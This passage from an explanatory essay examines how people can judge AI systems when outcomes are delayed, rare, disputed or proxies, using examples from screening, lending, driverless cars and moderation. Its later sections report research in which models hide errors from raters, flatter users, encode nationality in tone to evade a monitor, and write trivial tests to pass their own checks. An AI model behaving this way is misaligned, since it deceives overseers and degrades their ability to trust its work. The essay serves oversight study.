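In the trial, the AI group had 12% fewer interval cancers per woman, but the 95% confidence interval ran from 35% fewer to 18% more. The researchers had set out to rule out an increase of 20% or more and narrowly did so, but they could not show that AI support reduces interval cancers. The ASCO Post's *Interval Cancer Rate With AI-Supported Mammography Screening* puts the difference at 0.21 per 1,000 women, or about one woman in 4,800. The headline of Lund University's *AI support in breast cancer screening* includes the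 phrase "fewer missed cancer cases", which is true of the women in the trial, but the difference could be due to chance.

Several Swedish regions had begun using AI support before these results existed, so they had to rely on the cancers found at screening as an early substitute. By the time the interval cancer results were published, a newer version of the AI model had been available for over a year, according to Larsen, Lee and colleagues (2026), in *Performance across different versions of an artificial intelligence model*. Waiting would also have had drawbacks, because the regions are short of breast radiologists and would have gone without a method that found more cancers.

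### New loans always look safer

The number of decisions made before the first outcomes arrive is the number made per month multiplied by the delay in months. A bank that makes 200 three-year loans a month will make 7,200 loans before the first month's loans reach the end of their term. If its AI system had a fault from the start, the fault may have affected all of them.

The bank will see some defaults earlier, but early results can mislead. Suppose 9% of borrowers default, spread evenly over the three years. If the bank introduced a new AI system a year ago, only 3% of the borrowers it approved then will have defaulted so far, compared with 9% of those the old system approved three years ago. The new system will seem to have cut defaults by two thirds, even if it is no better.

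The risk department can avoid this mistake by comparing loans of the same age, such as first-year defaults under each system. But it then learns nothing about borrowers who get into difficulty in the third year. A system that predicts early defaults well but late ones poorly would look excellent for a long time.

### Blaming the wrong adviser

When a loan goes bad after three years, the bank also has to work out which of many earlier decisions was at fault. One AI system may have checked the applicant's income, another may have looked for fraud, and a third may have estimated the risk.

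Parakh and Feigh (2026), in *Biased Error Attribution in Multi-Agent Human-AI Systems Under Delayed Feedback*, studied a small version of this problem by analysing how 26 people played a naval battle game with two AI advisers. Each player had five aircraft and played six games of up to seven minutes. Every minute, DefenseAI recommended how many aircraft to send to protect the player's carrier, and OffenseAI recommended how many to send against the enemy's. The player then had 30 seconds to decide. A box at the end of the game showed the final score but displayed every negative score as zero, so a narrow defeat and a heavy one looked the same.

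Scores depended mostly on when players sent out their defenders. Players tended to do best if they waited and then sent them a few at a time. DefenseAI instead recommended sending several at once as soon as the enemy arrived. OffenseAI recommended attacking early, but attack timing affected the score less.

Players who had attacked early were more likely to do so again after a good game, but after a bad one they often switched to attacking late, even when they kept the same defensive strategy. By switching, they overrode OffenseAI, whose advice on timing mattered less, without correcting the defence that was losing them points. Parakh and Feigh interpret this as blaming the wrong adviser.

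But the players may not have blamed OffenseAI. All the aircraft came from the same pool of five, so a player who thought the defence was too weak could hold some back from the attack. Parakh and Feigh mention this possibility. After each game, they asked players how far they trusted each adviser and whether it had given bad advice, but they haven't yet analysed the answers.

The experiment also doesn't show that delay caused the mistake. Every player got the final score at the end, so no comparison group had immediate feedback, and everyone could watch a running score during the game. The strategy that Parakh and Feigh treat as best scored highest in these games, but they haven't proved that it is optimal. The results are best read as an illustration of how people can react strongly to a bad outcome and still change the wrong thing.

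Parakh and Feigh suggest that interfaces should show how much each decision contributed to the result. A bank could do part of this by saving each AI system's recommendation when it is made. Otherwise, a loan officer reviewing the decision three years later would have to rely on her memory of the advice, and she would already know how the loan had turned out.

### What a clean record can prove

When failures are rare, an overseer may have many outcomes but no failures to learn from. Suppose a hospital has used an AI system to suggest drug doses for 300 patients, and none has come to serious harm. The hospital wants to know how high the true risk could be.

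If the risk is p per patient and patients are independent of one another, the chance of seeing no harm in n patients is

(1 − p)ⁿ.

To find the highest risk that is still reasonably compatible with a clean record, set this chance to 5% and solve for p:

1. (1 − p)ⁿ = 0.05
2. n × ln(1 − p) = ln(0.05) ≈ −3
3. For small p, ln(1 − p) is almost exactly −p, so p ≈ 3/n.

Under the rule of three, if nothing has gone wrong in n cases, the 95% upper bound on the risk is about 3/n. The hospital's clean record of 300 patients is therefore compatible with a risk of serious harm as high as about 1%. Eypasch, Lefering and colleagues (1995), in *Probability of adverse events that have not yet occurred*, recommended the rule to surgeons who had not yet had a disastrous complication with a procedure.

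The same formula shows how easily a hospital can miss a danger. If the system seriously harms one patient in 1,000, there is a 74% chance that it will seriously harm none of the first 300 patients. The hospital would need about 3,000 patients to have a 95% chance of seeing at least one case.

The bound is deliberately pessimistic, not an estimate of the risk. If a second hospital has used another system on 3,000 patients without harm, the upper bound on that system's risk is 0.1%. This doesn't make the first hospital's system ten times as dangerous, because the only known difference is the number of patients. *Estimating Risk when Zero Events have been Observed* points out that combining several such bounds compounds their pessimism, and that comparisons between treatments can become incoherent.

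### How many miles make a car safe?

Driving is the best-known case of this problem, with very few fatal crashes per mile. *Driving to Safety*, a 2016 report by Kalra and Paddock for the research institute RAND, used American figures from 2013. For every 100 million miles that people drove, there were 1.09 deaths, 77 reported injuries and 190 reported crashes. By the rule of three, a fleet of driverless cars would have to cover 3 / 0.0000000109, or about 275 million miles, without a death to show that its death rate is no higher than the human one. A fleet of 100 cars driving day and night at 25 miles per hour would take 12.5 years to cover that distance.

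A good fleet could easily fail this test. If driverless cars had half the human death rate, they would still have only a 22% chance of covering 275 million miles without a death. A realistic test must therefore allow for some deaths and then check whether there are significantly fewer than human drivers would have caused. Kalra and Paddock calculate the distance as

miles = a × [(1.645 + 0.842) / (h − a)]²,

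where h is the human rate per mile and a is the fleet's true rate. The number 1.645 sets the chance of wrongly declaring the fleet safer at 5%, and 0.842 gives an 80% chance of detecting a real improvement. The gap between the two rates is squared, so halving it makes the test about four times as long.

The original calculation was for a fleet 20% safer than human drivers. The table adds a fleet 50% safer, using the same formula. The added fleet's figure for deaths is rough because it rests on only about six of them.

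| What the test has to show | Deaths | Reported injuries | Reported crashes |
|---|---|---|---|
| No worse than human drivers, if the fleet has no failures | 275 million miles | 3.9 million | 1.6 million |
| Better than human drivers, if it is really 50% safer | 1.1 billion miles | 16 million | 6.5 million |
| Better than human drivers, if it is really 20% safer | 11 billion miles | 161 million | 65 million |

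In 2016, no fleet had driven close to most of these distances. Google's self-driving car project, which later became Waymo, had driven 1.3 million miles by the end of 2015, with 11 crashes. Seven of these were too minor for California drivers to have to report. Counting all 11 gives a rate of about 850 per 100 million miles, over four times the human rate of 190 for reported crashes. Counting only the other four gives about 310, but with so few crashes the true rate could plausibly be anywhere from about 80 to 790. The human rate is well inside that range.

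Robotaxi companies have since driven many times that distance, enough to compare their crash and injury rates fairly with those of human drivers. Over 100 million miles, human drivers would have about 77 reported injuries, so a fleet with 38 is clearly doing better. But human drivers would have only about one death over that distance, and a fleet exactly as dangerous would have none about a third of the time, so 100 million miles is too few to show whether the fleet kills fewer people.

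The comparison also needs a fair human rate, which is hard to find. Kalra and Paddock cite an estimate that 25% of injuries and 60% of crashes go unreported, so a company that records every bump will look worse than it should. On the other hand, the national figures include motorcycles, bad weather and every kind of road, while a robotaxi company can choose where and when its cars drive. Human driving also keeps getting safer than it was in 1994, when there were 1.73 deaths per 100 million miles.

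A regulator can shorten the test by requiring it to show only that driverless cars are not much worse than human drivers. Kalra and Paddock mention this option, and MASAI took the same approach with cancer screening. If the regulator would accept a death rate up to 20% above the human rate, and the fleet's true rate is 20% below it, the required test distance falls from 11 billion miles to about 2.8 billion, which is still far too long for a trial before launch.

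### Telling a 5% error rate from a 7% one

Even common errors can be hard to track, because the number found in a sample varies by chance. Suppose an AI system got 5% of cases wrong last year and the risk department wants to know if that has risen to 7%. If it has, and the department checks 100 cases from each year, it should expect 5 errors from last year and 7 from this year. But the counts vary so much that roughly a quarter of such comparisons would show fewer errors this year than last.

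The department can work out how many cases it needs. If p₁ and p₂ are the two error rates, it needs

n = (1.96 + 0.84)² × [p₁(1 − p₁) + p₂(1 − p₂)] / (p₂ − p₁)²

outcomes from each period. The square brackets contain the amount of random variation, and the last term is the size of the change. The number 1.96 corresponds to 5% significance, so an unchanged system will appear to have changed in one comparison out of twenty. The number 0.84 gives 80% power, which is the chance of detecting the rise if it is real. With 5% and 7%, the formula gives 7.84 × (0.0475 + 0.0651) / 0.0004, or about 2,200 outcomes per period.

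| Error rate rises from 5% to | Outcomes needed in each period |
|---|---|
| 6% | 8,200 |
| 7% | 2,200 |
| 10% | 430 |
| 15% | 140 |

A loan officer who sees 20 outcomes a month would need more than nine years to collect 2,200, and another nine years for the comparison period. A risk department that sees 1,000 a month needs a little over two months for each period. The officer might still notice a very large drop in quality.

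In practice, the number of outcomes needed is usually higher. The formula assumes that outcomes are independent, but 20 borrowers in a town with one large employer may all get into trouble at the same time. Even a weak correlation of 0.05 within groups of 20 nearly doubles the number needed, to about 4,300. Errors in the records have a larger effect. If one label in ten is wrong at random, an error rate of 5% looks like 14% and a rate of 7% looks like 15.6%. The measured gap shrinks from 2 percentage points to 1.6 and the random variation around it grows, so label errors alone raise the number the department needs to about 7,700 outcomes per period.

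Frequent checking creates false alarms. If the department makes twelve independent comparisons a year, there is a 46% chance that at least one will show a significant change in a system that hasn't changed. The department can set a stricter threshold, but then it needs still more outcomes to detect a real decline.

### When a sound decision ends badly

A single outcome is even weaker evidence than a few hundred. Suppose a manager thinks a loan officer is equally likely to be careful or careless. Careful officers see 8% of their loans default, and careless ones see 12%. If the manager checks one loan and it has defaulted, the probability that the officer is careless rises from 50% to 12 / (12 + 8), or 60%. If the loan was repaid, the probability falls to 49%. Neither result is a good reason to reprimand or promote the officer.

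People often draw much stronger conclusions than this. In 1988, the psychologists Jonathan Baron and John Hershey named this tendency "outcome bias". They found that people judged the same decision more harshly when it had turned out badly, even though the decision-maker could not have known the outcome. Overseers can make the same mistake with an AI system. They may abandon a good system after one conspicuous failure, much as participants in the speed-dating experiments by Ahn and colleagues relied less on the AI after it had misled them once. They may also keep a reckless system because it has been lucky so far.

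Learning from a bad result is biased only when the result gets more weight than it deserves. If the manager knows that 8% was the right estimate of the risk and that the bank accepts such risks, she learns nothing new about the decision from a default. But if the 8% came from an AI system that might be wrong, the default is some evidence against that estimate.

Helzner (2026), in *Sensitivity to Subjective Expected Utility Maximization*, goes further and objects to using realised outcomes as a direct measure of decision quality. Besides the old argument that outcomes depend partly on luck, he argues that this measure ignores what the decision-maker believed and wanted at the time. He thinks the measure is defensible only under strong assumptions, for example that the decision-maker has suitable incentives and enough information to learn the true probabilities.

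As an alternative, Helzner measures how consistently a decision-maker, human or AI, chooses the option with the highest expected utility. An option's expected utility is the average value of its possible results, weighted by how likely the decision-maker thinks they are. In his model, the chance of choosing an option with expected utility u is proportional to exp(α × u), so a higher α means more consistent choices. If two options have expected utilities of 0.6 and 0.5, a decision-maker picks the better one 50% of the time with α = 0, 73% with α = 10, and 99% with α = 50. The method needs neither outcomes nor a list of correct answers. Helzner tried it on language models that had to choose which insurance claims to forward for investigation, a task for which he couldn't credibly produce an answer key.

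His objection is most convincing for single decisions, because luck largely averages out over thousands of them. A bank whose careless officers have a 12% default rate will eventually see the difference. But averaging doesn't remove luck that affects every case at once. If an unforeseeable recession doubles defaults, 10,000 bad outcomes will make sound decisions look poor.

Like other process checks, a consistency score can miss a bad forecast. An AI system that confidently predicts that all self-employed applicants will default can refuse them all and still get a perfect score.

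### Can large deployments make up for it?

One reply is that popular AI systems handle so many cases that outcomes soon accumulate. In *Autonomous Vehicle Safety*, a discussion on a system safety mailing list, a contributor asks why Kalra and Paddock assumed a fleet of only 100 cars. That fleet would take 400 years to drive the 8.8 billion miles needed to estimate, to within 20%, a death rate close to that of human drivers. A fleet of 100,000 cars, each driving one hour a day on 250 days a year, would take 14 years.

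The reply is right for failures that are common, clear and quick to appear. A system that handles a million cases a month collects 2,200 outcomes in under two hours, so its developer could detect a rise in errors from 5% to 7% the same day if somebody records the outcomes. With a large enough fleet, even deaths become frequent enough to measure. But the evidence comes from actual accidents, and if the cars are as dangerous as human drivers, about 96 people will die during those 8.8 billion miles. A regulator can use such a test to decide whether to keep the cars on the road, but the results come too late to help decide whether to allow them there in the first place.

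Using a system on more people does not shorten the delay either. Sweden invites about a million women a year for screening. If every region had switched to AI support on the same day, the programme would have invited about two million women before the first of them had completed two years of follow-up. The estimate of interval cancers would be much more precise than MASAI's, but it would not arrive any earlier, and any fault would have affected far more women in the meantime.

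Large totals can also hide a serious fault in a rare kind of case. Suppose an AI system answers a million tax questions a month. A hundred come from people with an unusual residence status, and the system gets half of those wrong, compared with 2% of the rest. It makes about 20,048 errors a month, instead of the 20,000 expected if its error rate were 2% for everyone. The monthly total typically varies by about 140 up or down by chance, so nobody would notice the extra 48 errors from the total alone.

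Someone who looked at those hundred questions separately would find 50 errors instead of the expected 2, but she would have to know which group to look at. If she checks 1,000 groups at the 5% significance level, about 50 will look unusual even if the system works equally well for every group. With a stricter threshold, she would still catch a fault as extreme as this one, but could miss a group whose error rate has risen from 2% to 6%.

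Each rare group also needs a full sample of its own. By the rule of three, a fleet must drive 3.9 million miles without an injury to show that driverless cars cause no more injuries than human drivers. If fog is no more dangerous for human drivers than other weather, showing the same for driving in fog takes 3.9 million miles in fog without an injury. If 1% of the fleet's miles are in fog, it must drive about 390 million miles in total.

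## What if no outcome would show whether the AI was right?

A bank eventually learns whether a borrower repaid, but a content moderator who removes a post may never learn whether it was abusive, because no later event settles the question.

Outcomes may not show whether an AI system was right if people disagree about the right answer, if the records contain only a stand-in for the result that matters, or if the person judging the system sees only part of what it did.

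### When people disagree about the right answer

If the author of a removed post appeals, a second moderator reviews it, and the platform records that moderator's decision as the correct label. But this decision is also an opinion, and Guerdan and colleagues note that such labels can vary substantially with who the raters are, what context they see and how the instructions are worded.

Suppose 60% of a platform's moderators would remove a certain post and 40% would keep it. If the platform takes the majority vote of three randomly chosen moderators, the chance that the label is "remove" is

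0.6³ + 3 × 0.6² × 0.4 = 64.8%.

More than a third of panels would therefore record the opposite answer. A panel of a hundred would nearly always vote to remove the post, but its single label would not show that 40% of moderators disagree.

Disagreement among moderators also limits how often any AI system can agree with them. If half of all posts are clear-cut and moderators split 60 to 40 on the rest, the best possible system will agree with a randomly chosen moderator on all the clear posts and 60% of the others, or 80% overall. An overseer who sees 80% agreement might conclude that the system gets a fifth of its decisions wrong. She can estimate the highest achievable rate by having several moderators label the same posts independently, but she still won't know who is right about the contested ones.

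Essay marking has the same problem, even when markers agree closely. Guerdan and colleagues distinguish reliability, which is whether a measurement gives consistent results, from validity, which is whether it captures what people meant to measure. If two markers both favour long essays, their marks will be reliable and an AI system trained on those marks will agree with both of them, but this agreement doesn't show that the longer essays are better.

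A platform or an examination board can avoid this difficulty by defining the right answer as, for example, whatever its senior panel decides. Outcome feedback then works normally, because an AI system's predictions can be checked against the panel's rulings. But a critic who thinks the panel misreads a dialect or undervalues an unusual style of argument will not accept the system's high accuracy in predicting its rulings as a defence.

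### When the recorded result stands in for another one

People often agree on what matters but cannot observe it. Guerdan and colleagues write Y* for the outcome people care about and Y for the proxy outcome in the records. A hospital may care about medical need but record the cost of care. A court may care about new crimes but record new arrests, and an employer may care about job performance but record the manager's reviews.

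In their framework, a developer builds two models. A measurement model links Y* to the available data, and a prediction model forecasts the measurement model's output. The developer can test the prediction model on past cases that it hasn't seen, but she can't do the same for the measurement model because no case has a recorded Y*. Many developers never state a measurement model and treat Y as if it were Y*. Guerdan and colleagues list five published methods for combining human and AI judgement that make this assumption.

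Suppose a hospital has 200 places on a programme of extra care and gives them to the patients with the highest predicted costs. Half of the hospital's patients live near a clinic, and the other half live far away and see a doctor less often.

| Patients | Number | Yearly cost of care per patient |
|---|---|---|
| Near, severely ill | 100 | €10,000 |
| Near, moderately ill | 100 | €7,000 |
| Far, severely ill | 100 | €6,000 |
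| Far, moderately ill | 100 | €4,000 |

A model that predicts every cost to the euro fills the programme with patients who live near the clinic. Half of the places go to moderately ill people, while 100 severely ill people get none. The bills at the end of the year match every prediction. Guerdan and colleagues cite a well-known real case, in which Obermeyer and colleagues (2019) traced racial disparities in access to health resources to a poor choice of label. That model predicted the cost of care instead of medical need.

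Arrests can mislead a court in a similar way. Leaving wrongful arrests aside,

P(new arrest) = P(new crime) × P(arrest, given a new crime).

If one defendant has a 40% chance of reoffending in a district where police catch a quarter of offenders, and another has a 20% chance in a district where police catch half, both have a 10% chance of a new arrest. A perfect forecast of arrests would give them the same score, although the first is twice as likely to commit a crime.

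Chouldechova and colleagues proposed a thought experiment, the "Oracle Test", for finding such problems before launch. The developer imagines a model that predicts the proxy with perfect accuracy and asks what concerns remain. Those concerns are about the choice of outcome.

Guerdan and colleagues also recommend checking a model trained on one proxy against several others. A child-welfare agency could check whether a model that predicts foster placements also identifies the children who later go to hospital. If it does, the agency has some evidence that placements and hospital visits both reflect real danger. The check is much weaker when the proxies share a flaw. The hospital would have this problem if it compared predicted costs with the number of diagnoses on file, because patients who rarely see a doctor have both fewer diagnoses and lower bills.

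### When the judge sees only part of what happened

Developers train many AI assistants by reinforcement learning from human feedback. People compare pairs of outputs, and the training makes the preferred kind more likely. *When Your AIs Deceive You* (Lang, Foote and colleagues, 2024) analyses what this training rewards when those people can't see everything the assistant did.

In one example, an AI assistant is supposed to install graphics software on a user's computer, and a human rater reads the log. The assistant can skip the installation, attempt it normally, or attempt it with error messages suppressed. If the log is empty, the rater can't tell whether the assistant skipped the task or hid a failure.

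Suppose an installation has a 50% chance of success. Success is worth 10, skipping is worth 0, a visible failure is worth −5 and a hidden failure is worth −6. A rater who sees an empty log thinks it equally likely that the assistant skipped the task or hid a failure, so the rater values an empty log at −3.

| What the assistant does | True average value | Average value judging by the log |
|---|---|---|
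| Attempts the installation and shows errors | 2.5 | 2.5 |
| Attempts the installation and hides errors | 2.0 | 3.5 |
| Skips the installation | 0 | −3.0 |

Hiding errors is worse for the user but looks best, so training favours it. These values are illustrative, but they reproduce the average overestimate of 1.5 that Lang and colleagues report for the same odds and degree of suspicion.

Their model of the rater also allows for inconsistent choices. The chance of preferring run A to run B is

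1 / (1 + exp(−β × (apparent value of A − apparent value of B))),

where a higher β means a more consistent rater. With β = 1, a rater who compares a hidden failure (−3 by appearance) with a visible one (−5) prefers the hidden failure 88% of the time.

A more suspicious rater would help here. If a rater who sees an empty log gives probability h to a hidden failure, hiding looks better than showing whenever −6 × h is above −5, or h is below 83%. But suspicion causes trouble in another example, where a successful installation normally leaves no message and the assistant can choose to produce a long log that the rater would prefer not to read. Training produced an assistant that skipped the installation when raters were 90% confident that silence meant success, and one that always wrote the long log when they were only 10% confident.

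Lang and colleagues call these two failures "deceptive inflation" and "overjustification". In deceptive inflation, the assistant looks better than the truly best assistant would, because the rater overestimates it more. In overjustification, the assistant reduces the rater's underestimates in a way that leaves the user worse off. They prove that if events fully determine what the rater sees, any worse assistant that training favours over the best one must show at least one of these failures.

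The researchers also tried to correct the training by supplying exactly what the rater would believe after seeing each log. Ordinary training did not produce the best behaviour in any of the four settings. The corrected training produced it in three, though the researchers attributed one of those successes to luck. In the fourth, the ratings did not contain enough information to identify what the rater wanted. These were tiny simulated tasks with an artificial rater. With real people, a developer would have to estimate what each rater believes about the things that rater can't see.

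### The GPT-4o update of April 2025

Users who rate a chatbot's answer usually don't see the results of following it. In April 2025, OpenAI updated GPT-4o, the model then behind ChatGPT, and made it sycophantic, meaning overly agreeable. According to OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), the updated model flattered users, validated their doubts, fuelled anger and urged impulsive actions.

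OpenAI had added a reward signal based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, and had changed how the model used fresh data and its memory of earlier conversations. Each change had looked beneficial when tested separately. OpenAI believes that together they weakened its main reward signal, which had been limiting sycophancy. It also believes the user ratings probably amplified the shift toward sycophancy, because users can favour agreeable answers.

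The checks before launch didn't stop the update. Results from OpenAI's standard tests generally looked good, and users in a small trial seemed to like the new version. Some expert testers said its behaviour felt slightly off, but OpenAI had no launch test for sycophancy and went ahead because of the positive signals from users. The rollout finished on Friday 25 April. By Sunday the problem was clear, and on Monday OpenAI began restoring the previous version.

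This is the company's own early account, and it doesn't separate the effect of the ratings from the effects of the other changes. But it does show how ratings can mislead both in training, where they rewarded the wrong behaviour, and in the user trial, where users rated the result well. Adding more users to the trial would not have helped, because users liked the flawed behaviour.

Ratings are still useful for finding other faults because, as OpenAI points out, a thumbs-down usually means something went wrong. In an earlier statement, *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, the company said it had focused too much on short-term feedback and would give heavy weight to long-term satisfaction. Long-term satisfaction is probably a better proxy for whether the advice was good, but a person can stay satisfied for years with advice that harmed them.

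### Checking the steps

When results can't show whether an AI system was right, the main alternative is to check how it did the work. In process supervision, the overseer judges each step separately. In 2022, Uesato and colleagues proposed training language models with this feedback, and Lightman and colleagues studied it further in 2023.

An overseer who examines each step can catch a faulty method even when it gives the right answer. For example, someone who simplifies 16/64 by crossing out the two sixes gets 1/4, which is correct. An outcome check would reward this method, but anyone who examined the step would reject it. The same method turns 13/39 into 1/9, when the right answer is 1/3.

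However, the overseer has to recognise bad steps, and a wrong step can look plausible. If 2% of the steps she approves are wrong, independently of one another, a 20-step argument in which she approved every step is sound only 67% of the time (0.98²⁰). Steps that each look acceptable can also add up to something she would reject.

In *MONA*, Farquhar, Varma and colleagues (2025) demonstrated this second problem with a small Google language model that reviewed invented loan applications. The model first rewrote each application without the applicant's nationality, then approved or refused the loan using only the rewritten text. A monitor penalised any mention of nationality. The researchers built the data so that nationality always matched the recorded correct decision, while cash flow matched it only 70% of the time.

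After ordinary reinforcement learning, the model almost never triggered the monitor, yet it scored higher than it could have without using nationality. It had learned to encode nationality in the tone of the rewritten text. For one Welsh applicant, the model wrote approvingly of a "very low debt-to-income ratio". When the researchers changed only "Welsh" to "English", the model wrote a warning that the applicant had very little disposable income.

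### Approving steps without rewarding results

Farquhar and colleagues' remedy, which they call myopic optimization with non-myopic approval (MONA), changes what the system gains from each step. Ordinary reinforcement learning chooses a step to maximize

reward now + expected rewards from all later steps.

MONA chooses it to maximize

reward now + the overseer's approval,

where approval is the overseer's forecast of how useful the step will be. The system gains nothing from a step that merely makes a later reward easier to get.

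Another of their experiments shows why this matters. A model wrote tests for a program and then wrote the program, and its reward for the program depended on passing those tests. Suppose thorough and trivial tests both earn 0.9 for being valid, but the program will pass half of the thorough ones and all of the trivial ones. Ordinary training adds the two rewards, giving 1.4 for thorough tests and 1.9 for trivial ones, so it favours trivial tests. With MONA, the reward for writing the tests is 0.9 either way, so trivial tests have no advantage. If the overseer also gives some approval to tests that look useful, thorough tests earn more.

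In the real experiment, ordinary training did produce trivial tests and poor programs that scored highly. The MONA model scored lower on its own tests but did better on high-quality tests the researchers kept back. In the loan experiment, the MONA model's decisions no longer depended on nationality.

The problem can return if outcomes influence the approval. In one version of the loan experiment, Farquhar and colleagues based approval on how well a fixed copy of a model scored when it made the loan decision. The rewritten applications again carried hints about nationality. The overseer therefore has to approve a step based on whether it looks good in advance.

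MONA therefore can't correct an overseer who is wrong about which steps are good. It also doesn't prevent cheating within one step, such as writing a program that recognises each test and prints the expected answer, or flattering the user in a reply. And it gives up good strategies that the overseer would not understand. Farquhar and colleagues did not recommend it for the systems of early 2025, because they thought the risks it addresses were still limited.

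*Extending MONA in Camera Dropbox* (2026) re-examined a third experiment, a simple grid game in which the player should push one block into a hole but can cheat by blocking a camera and then scoring twice. The published data confirmed that ordinary training led to cheating in 91.5% of cases and MONA with an ideal overseer in none. In small pilot runs, the best version with a learned overseer, a model trained to give the approval, also showed no cheating, so someone who counted only cheating would have rated it equal to the version with the ideal overseer. But it produced the intended behaviour only 11.9% of the time, compared with 99.9% for the ideal overseer.

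### Scoring against a written rubric

A rubric is a written list of criteria that a person or another AI system can score one by one. An essay rubric might give up to five marks each for a clear thesis, use of evidence, treatment of objections and structure. Markers who share a rubric will probably disagree less, and a student can see how many marks they got for each criterion.

But a rubric is itself a proxy outcome. Suppose an original essay that examines one source in depth gets 12 marks out of 20, while a formulaic essay with many superficial references and a token objection gets 18. An AI system trained to earn marks will write the second kind of essay. The examiners can add a criterion for depth, but the system will then learn to do whatever earns marks on that criterion.

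A criterion also has no effect until somebody scores it. When OpenAI released the April 2025 update, its Model Spec, the document that describes how its models should behave, already explicitly discouraged sycophancy. But none of the tests OpenAI used to decide on the launch measured sycophancy, and the company has since said that it is adding one that does.

Even factual questions may need a rubric. Jain, Bridgers and colleagues (2025), in *Human-AI Complementarity*, asked people to check sentences written by Google's AI model Gemini. A sentence counted as accurate only if every claim in it was accurate, and a claim counted as accurate if no reputable source contradicted it. Opinions counted as accurate if they were reasonable and widely held. These rules are workable, but a widespread mistake would pass if no reputable source had challenged it.

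### Looking for answers that cannot all be true

A consistency test looks for contradictions, so the overseer doesn't need to know the right answer. If a credit model gives an applicant a 10% chance of defaulting in the first year and an 8% chance of defaulting within three years, at least one figure is wrong, because the three years include the first.

The overseer can also change a detail that should not matter and see whether the decision changes. Farquhar and colleagues exposed the hidden use of nationality in the loan experiment this way, after the monitor had missed it. If replacing "Welsh" with "English" changes the decision, the overseer has found a fault without knowing whether either applicant would repay. But she has to think of testing nationality.

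Passing a consistency test proves much less than failing one. Suppose an AI system answers 100 yes-or-no questions and then answers the opposite version of each. If it contradicts itself on 12 questions, exactly one answer in each of those pairs is wrong. In the other 88 pairs, both answers are right or both are wrong. The system has made between 12 and 188 errors in 200 answers, so its error rate is between 6% and 94%. If it never contradicts itself, its error rate could be anywhere from 0% to 100%.

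Consistency can still be useful evidence of accuracy in practice. Jain and colleagues built an AI fact-checker that searched the web, and ran it 50 times on each of 1,918 sentences. They discarded runs with formatting errors, took the majority verdict of the rest, and measured confidence by the share of those runs that agreed with it. The fact-checker was correct on 87.7% of the sentences overall, but on only 60.5% of the 280 sentences where no more than 62% of the runs agreed.

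These figures imply about 236 errors, of which about 111 were among the 280 sentences with the least consistent verdicts. The other 125 or so, more than half, were among sentences where the fact-checker's verdicts were mostly consistent. An overseer who reviewed only the inconsistent verdicts would have missed these errors.

### Which kinds of AI help mislead fact-checkers

An overseer who can't judge an AI system's work alone might ask another AI system for help. Jain and colleagues tested this on the 280 difficult sentences. Three specially trained raters had checked each sentence, and their majority verdict served as the label for comparison. Ten groups of online workers, averaging about 72 people each, then rated sentences with either no help or one of nine kinds of help from the AI fact-checker.

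The help ranged from a list of search results to a full report with quotations from websites, reasoning, a verdict and a confidence score. The researchers warned the workers that the information could be misleading. The table compares three of the groups. The 45% follows from the other numbers and is not itself a published figure.

| Help shown | Accuracy when the AI verdict was right | Accuracy when the AI verdict was wrong | Accuracy overall |
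|---|---|---|---|
| None | 71.3% | 61.5% | 67.3% |
| Search results and quotations | 79.3% | 64.0% | 73.3% |
| Search results, quotations, reasoning and verdict | 86% | about 45% | 69.8% |

Workers who saw the AI's reasoning and verdict did best when the AI was right, but much worse than unaided workers when it was wrong. Adding a confidence score did not prevent this harm. Showing a verdict and confidence score without the reasoning also led workers to follow wrong answers. A verdict alone had no statistically significant harmful effect, though the result was close to the threshold.

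Quotations without any AI conclusion were the only kind of help that significantly raised overall accuracy. They helped when the AI verdict was right and did no detectable harm when it was wrong. This may be partly because the fact-checker sometimes drew the wrong conclusion from good evidence, so workers who saw only the evidence could draw a better one. Quotations also let workers see more of what they were judging, instead of giving them a verdict to agree with. In their chatbot experiments, Jones and colleagues found that persuasive advice posed a similar danger when people saw no outcomes.

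Showing workers two reports that argued for opposite verdicts avoided the harm but did not help them. The reports were long, and workers may have ignored them. A bonus for accuracy did not stop workers from following wrong verdicts in the reports that included reasoning.

Overall accuracy was highest, at 91.3%, when the AI fact-checker decided the sentences on which it was consistent and the majority vote of several workers with quotations decided the other 280. It was 89.3% when the workers had no help, and 87.7% when the AI decided everything. The gain may be somewhat overstated, because the researchers chose the 62% cut-off on the same sentences and some of the workers with quotations had taken part in earlier rounds.

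Practice changed the results. In a later round, unaided workers rated 82.7% of all sentences correctly, up from 75.1% in the first round. On the difficult sentences, quotations no longer gave workers a significant advantage, and workers were less accurate with the full report and a confidence score than with no help. A company that had chosen a form of help based on the earlier results would have needed to test it again.

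Such a test needs sentences whose correct labels are already known. The researchers could tell helpful reports from misleading ones only because trained raters had established the answers separately. Jain and colleagues expect reliable labels to become harder to collect as AI improves, and suggest there may already be no good way to get them for some subjects, such as moral reasoning.

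## What is a track record worth after the algorithm, data or task changes?

Suppose a bank has the outcomes of 1,000 past decisions by its AI system. None are missing, they arrived promptly, the decisions did not alter them, and they measure what the bank cares about. Even this track record describes only how well one system did one task on one mix of applicants.

If the mix of applicants changes, the bank can often use the old outcomes to correct for it. After an update to the system, those outcomes still provide some evidence, but usually only as much as a far smaller number of cases from the updated system would. If the bank gives the system a new task, the old outcomes may provide almost no evidence of how well it will do.

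### When the mix of cases changes

Covariate shift means that the mix of cases changes while the right answer for each kind of case stays the same. Suppose 90% of the bank's applications are easy, and the system gets 2% of them wrong. The other 10% are hard, and it gets 20% of those wrong. Its overall error rate is

0.9 × 2% + 0.1 × 20% = 3.8%.

The bank then takes over a smaller lender with many self-employed customers, and half of all applications are now hard. The error rate becomes

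0.5 × 2% + 0.5 × 20% = 11%.

The system is no worse at either kind of application, but it now makes nearly three times as many mistakes. The bank can work this out on the day of the takeover, before any new loan has had time to fail, because its old record contains outcomes for both kinds. It reweights them, giving each old case a weight of

share of this kind now / share of this kind in the old record.

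Each easy case counts as 0.5 / 0.9, or about 0.56 of a case, and each hard one as 0.5 / 0.1, or 5 cases.

The new estimate is less certain than the old one because only 100 of the 1,000 old cases were hard, and each now counts five times as much. The 95% confidence interval was about 2.7% to 4.9% for the old mix and is about 7% to 15% for the new one.

Reweighting also requires that the old record include every kind of case in the new mix. Suppose 45% of the new applications are easy, 45% are hard, and 10% come from people who work across the border, to whom the bank has never lent. Their share of the old record is zero, so calculating their weight would mean dividing by zero. The easy and hard applications contribute 9.9 percentage points of error and the cross-border workers could add anything from 0 to 10, so the overall error rate is between 9.9% and 19.9%. As with refused applicants,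 reweighting fails if the bank's files omit whatever makes an application hard. The bank then won't notice that the mix has changed.

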